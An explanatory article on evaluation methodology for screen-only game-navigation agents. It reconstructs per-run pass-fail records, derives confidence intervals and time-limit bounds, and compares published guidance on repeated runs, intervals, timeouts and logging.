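| Task | Walk from the first bonfire to the second-floor landing in six stages, with enemies switched off and no jumping |
| Agents | Naive, FSM and Full, which see only the screen |
| Overlap with training | The shared vision model learned from images of this game |
| Stage success | The screen matches a stored image of the target view within the time limit; match threshold not published |
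| Full-run success | All six stages passed without a timeout |
| Start | A fixed position before the first target view, with the camera lined up |
| Reset | After a timeout, the software loads a saved game and the run continues; which save is unclear |
| Limit | A fixed time per stage, the same in all runs; value not published |
| Memory between runs | Not published for Full, the only agent with a memory |

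| Result | Naive | FSM | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs started and excluded | not published | not published | not published |
| Runs reported | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Full successes (95% interval, derived) | 2 of 10 (3–56%) | 5 of 10 (19–81%) | 2 of 10 (3–56%) |
| Stages 1, 2, 5 and 6, all runs | 10 of 10 each | 10 of 10 each | 10 of 10 each |
| Stage 3, all runs | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Stage 4, all runs | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
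| Stage 4, runs that reached it unaided (derived) | 2 of 2 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Failed stage attempts (derived) | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| Timeouts and manual stops among these | not published | not published | not published |
| Mean time per stage | 84.9 s | 70.6 s | 99.0 s |
| Mean time per run, without reloading (derived) | 8.5 min | 7.1 min | 9.9 min |
| Computing cost | not published | not published | not published |

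The last part is the pass-fail record of every run. The paper gives only totals for each stage, but on this route all failures were at stages 3 and 4, so the totals and the number of full successes are enough to reconstruct the record:

| Stages failed in the run (derived) | Naive | FSM | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Only stage 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Only stage 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stages 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

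The published totals don't allow this on most of the other routes. If evaluators publish a file with one row per run, readers won't have to work out the results from totals. Each row would give the run's date, the result and duration of each stage, the reason the run ended, and whether it began from a saved game. The file for the whole game study would have 180 rows.

### What the missing entries would show

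The most important missing entry is the time limit. A reader who knew it could tell how much of FSM's shorter average stage time comes from faster walking and how much from fewer timeouts. If the limit was 200 seconds and every failed attempt lasted that long, the stages FSM passed would have taken 54 seconds on average, and those Naive passed would have taken 62. The gap would then be about 8 seconds instead of the published 14.

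The published times also seem to disagree about what the limit was. On the Undead Parish route, Naive's stage times have a mean of 184.6 seconds and a standard deviation of 143.7. If all times lie between 0 and a limit L and their mean is m, their variance can't exceed m(L − m). The limit must therefore have been at least

$$184.6+\frac{143.7^2}{184.6}\approx 296\text{ seconds}.$$

On Grand Archives, Naive's times have a mean of 84.9 seconds and a standard deviation of only 56.8. Naive failed stage 3 in eight of ten runs. If those eight attempts lasted until the limit, the average time for stage 3 was at least 0.8L. When one of six stages has an average that is d seconds above the overall mean, the standard deviation is at least d/√5. So

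$$0.8L-84.9\le 56.8\sqrt5\quad\Rightarrow\quad L\le 265\text{ seconds}.$$

The two can't both be true of a single limit. The limit may have differed between games, although Xu and colleagues write that all runs had the same one. Someone may also have stopped some attempts early, or the averages may leave out some failed attempts. The limit and the individual stage times would probably show which explanation is right.

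The reasons for termination should be easy to add, because the testing software recorded whether each stage ended with a match, a timeout or a manual stop. If one of Naive's eight failed runs ended because the game crashed, excluding that run would make its success rate 2 of 9, or 22%. Manual stops were probably rare, since the software could run the tests unattended.

The number of runs started would show how much the exclusions could change the success rate. If FSM had started twelve runs and the evaluators had dropped two, its success rate over all twelve would be between 5/12 and 7/12.

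The order of the runs matters most for Full. If Full kept its memory from one run to the next, its ten runs were not independent, and later runs may have gone better or worse than earlier ones. A reader who knows the order could check for a trend, though with ten runs they could detect only a strong one.

Finally, a reader needs to know how often the image matching is wrong. A person could watch a sample of recordings and count the missed arrivals and the false matches. Small error rates add up over a route. If the software missed 2% of real arrivals at each stage, it would record 11% of full runs as failures for an agent that always reached all six targets.

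### Two ways to describe the comparison

Here is a summary of the Grand Archives results that overstates them:

> FSM clearly outperforms the other agents on Grand Archives. Its success rate is 50%, two and a half times that of Naive, and it is 17% faster. Adding memory makes the agent worse. FSM passes 88% of stages, so it has nearly solved the route.

All the numbers are correct, but the conclusions don't follow. The "two and a half times" and the claim about memory both come from a difference of three successful runs. The 17% includes time spent on failed stages. The 88% counts stages that FSM passed after a reset, and FSM still failed half of its full runs.

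The data support this version:

> On Grand Archives, FSM finished 5 of 10 full runs without a reset (95% interval 19% to 81%). Naive and Full each finished 2 of 10 (3% to 56%). FSM's lead over each of them is 30 percentage points (interval −11 to 60), so we can't tell from these runs which agent finishes more often. All failures were at stages 3 and 4. Naive failed stage 3 in eight runs, and Full failed stage 4 in eight. The intervals assume independent runs and apply only to this route, starting position and time limit.

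Xu and colleagues take Full's result on this route as a sign that simple visual memory "can sometimes hurt robustness", but 2 successes against 5 can't establish that. They are more careful elsewhere, concluding that FSM does not consistently beat Naive and describing six hand-picked routes as too few for broad statistical claims.

Other results from the game study need similar care:

| Result | Too strong | Supported |
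|---|---|---|
| Naive, *Elden Ring*: 0 of 10 | Naive can't finish this route. | Naive finished none of 10 runs (95% interval 0% to 31%). |
| Naive and Full, Grand Archives: 2 of 10 each | Memory makes no difference. | Both finished 2 of 10 runs. The interval for the difference is −34 to 34 points. |
| Naive, last stage of Grand Archives: 10 of 10 | Naive always reaches the end. | Naive passed the last stage in all 10 runs, but 8 of them needed a saved game after an earlier failure. |
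| FSM, all routes: 12 of 60 | FSM finishes a fifth of game routes. | FSM finished 12 of 60 runs on these six routes, and none of its 30 runs on three of them. |

### Published guidance on repeated runs

Most published guidance concerns benchmarks with many short tasks, so it needs some adapting for a single long route. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduced a draft guide in January 2026. The draft, NIST AI 800-2, covers both language models and agent systems.

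The guides all recommend repeating runs, but some do so more firmly than others. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticizes the draft for treating the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement because they show how consistent an agent is. The researchers themselves used five runs per task.

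*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is closer to NIST's draft. This network of government bodies, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, recommends several trials per item but lets the evaluator's budget determine the number. It asks evaluators to document their choice and, where possible, to calculate how many items they need.

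Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, also ran each agent five times, on 164 programming problems. Five runs are reasonable for a benchmark with that many problems, but too few for a single route. An agent that finished two of five runs would have an interval from 5% to 85%.

### Guidance on intervals and claims

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for a standard error, a confidence interval or a Bayesian interval with the results, and doesn't prefer one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for small evaluations, prioritizes intervals and the sizes of differences over significance tests, and recommends intervals for the difference between two systems. By that standard, the interval of −11 to 60 in the supported summary matters more than the separate intervals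 for each agent.

NIST's *New Report* introduces another guide, NIST AI 800-3, which recommends that evaluators state whether a score describes a fixed set of questions or similar questions in general. The Grand Archives results support only claims about a fixed set.

A claim that an agent meets a required standard also needs an interval. *HiBayES* (2025) gives the example of an overall accuracy of 82% published without sample sizes or uncertainty, from which readers can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold. If a game studio wanted an agent that finishes at least half of its runs, FSM's 5 of 10 would meet that standard exactly, but its true rate could be well below half.

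Kress-Gazit and colleagues, who compared the pancake-flipping policies, also want papers on robot policies to include the experimental conditions, several measures besides the success rate, a statistical analysis and a description of the failures. On Grand Archives, the counts show where the agents fail, and a description would explain why. Stage 3 needs a sharp right turn into a side corridor behind the camera, but brightly lit bookshelves draw the agents straight ahead.

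Inconsistent reporting is an old problem in the field. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) complained that navigation research had produced a "plethora of sometimes incompatible task definitions and evaluation protocols".

### Guidance on timeouts, cost and records

Timeouts get less attention than intervals. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has no rule for scoring them. It leaves agent evaluations to other guidance, including NIST's draft and an example protocol from METR. Researchers at Princeton University use "timeout" to mean that a service failed to answer the agent in time, and they recommend causing such faults deliberately to see how the agent copes. A report should say whether "timeout" means that the agent ran out of time or that a service failed to respond in time.

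Kapoor and colleagues are more concerned with cost. They compared published coding agents with simple alternatives, such as calling a model again when its program failed the example tests. Retrying with gradually increasing randomness was about as accurate as the best published agent, and one of the published agents cost more than 50 times as much. Their argument implies that a report on a long route should include the average cost of a run and the number of attempts the agent had.

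They also warn that developers can fit an agent to a benchmark without intending to. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70–80% of the items to adjust the test setup and keeping 20–30% for the final result. With six routes, that would leave only one or two for the final result. It may be more practical to use all six and list those the developers saw while building the agent.

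The network wants evaluators to keep full logs, including the agent's interactions with its environment, along with the model version, code version and settings. It also wants labels that separate debugging runs from final ones, which would make pilots and exclusions easy to count. Princeton University's researchers go further and consider publishing transcripts essential for judging safety. They say NIST's draft describes this as an emerging practice. They also want the variation between runs of each task reported, which readers could calculate from a pass-fail record.

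Evaluators of agents can also use the checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* by Zhu and colleagues, which the network recommends. They can use it to check whether a task requires the ability it is meant to test and whether a recorded success is real. For the game study, the second check would require the missing comparison of the image matching with a person's judgement.
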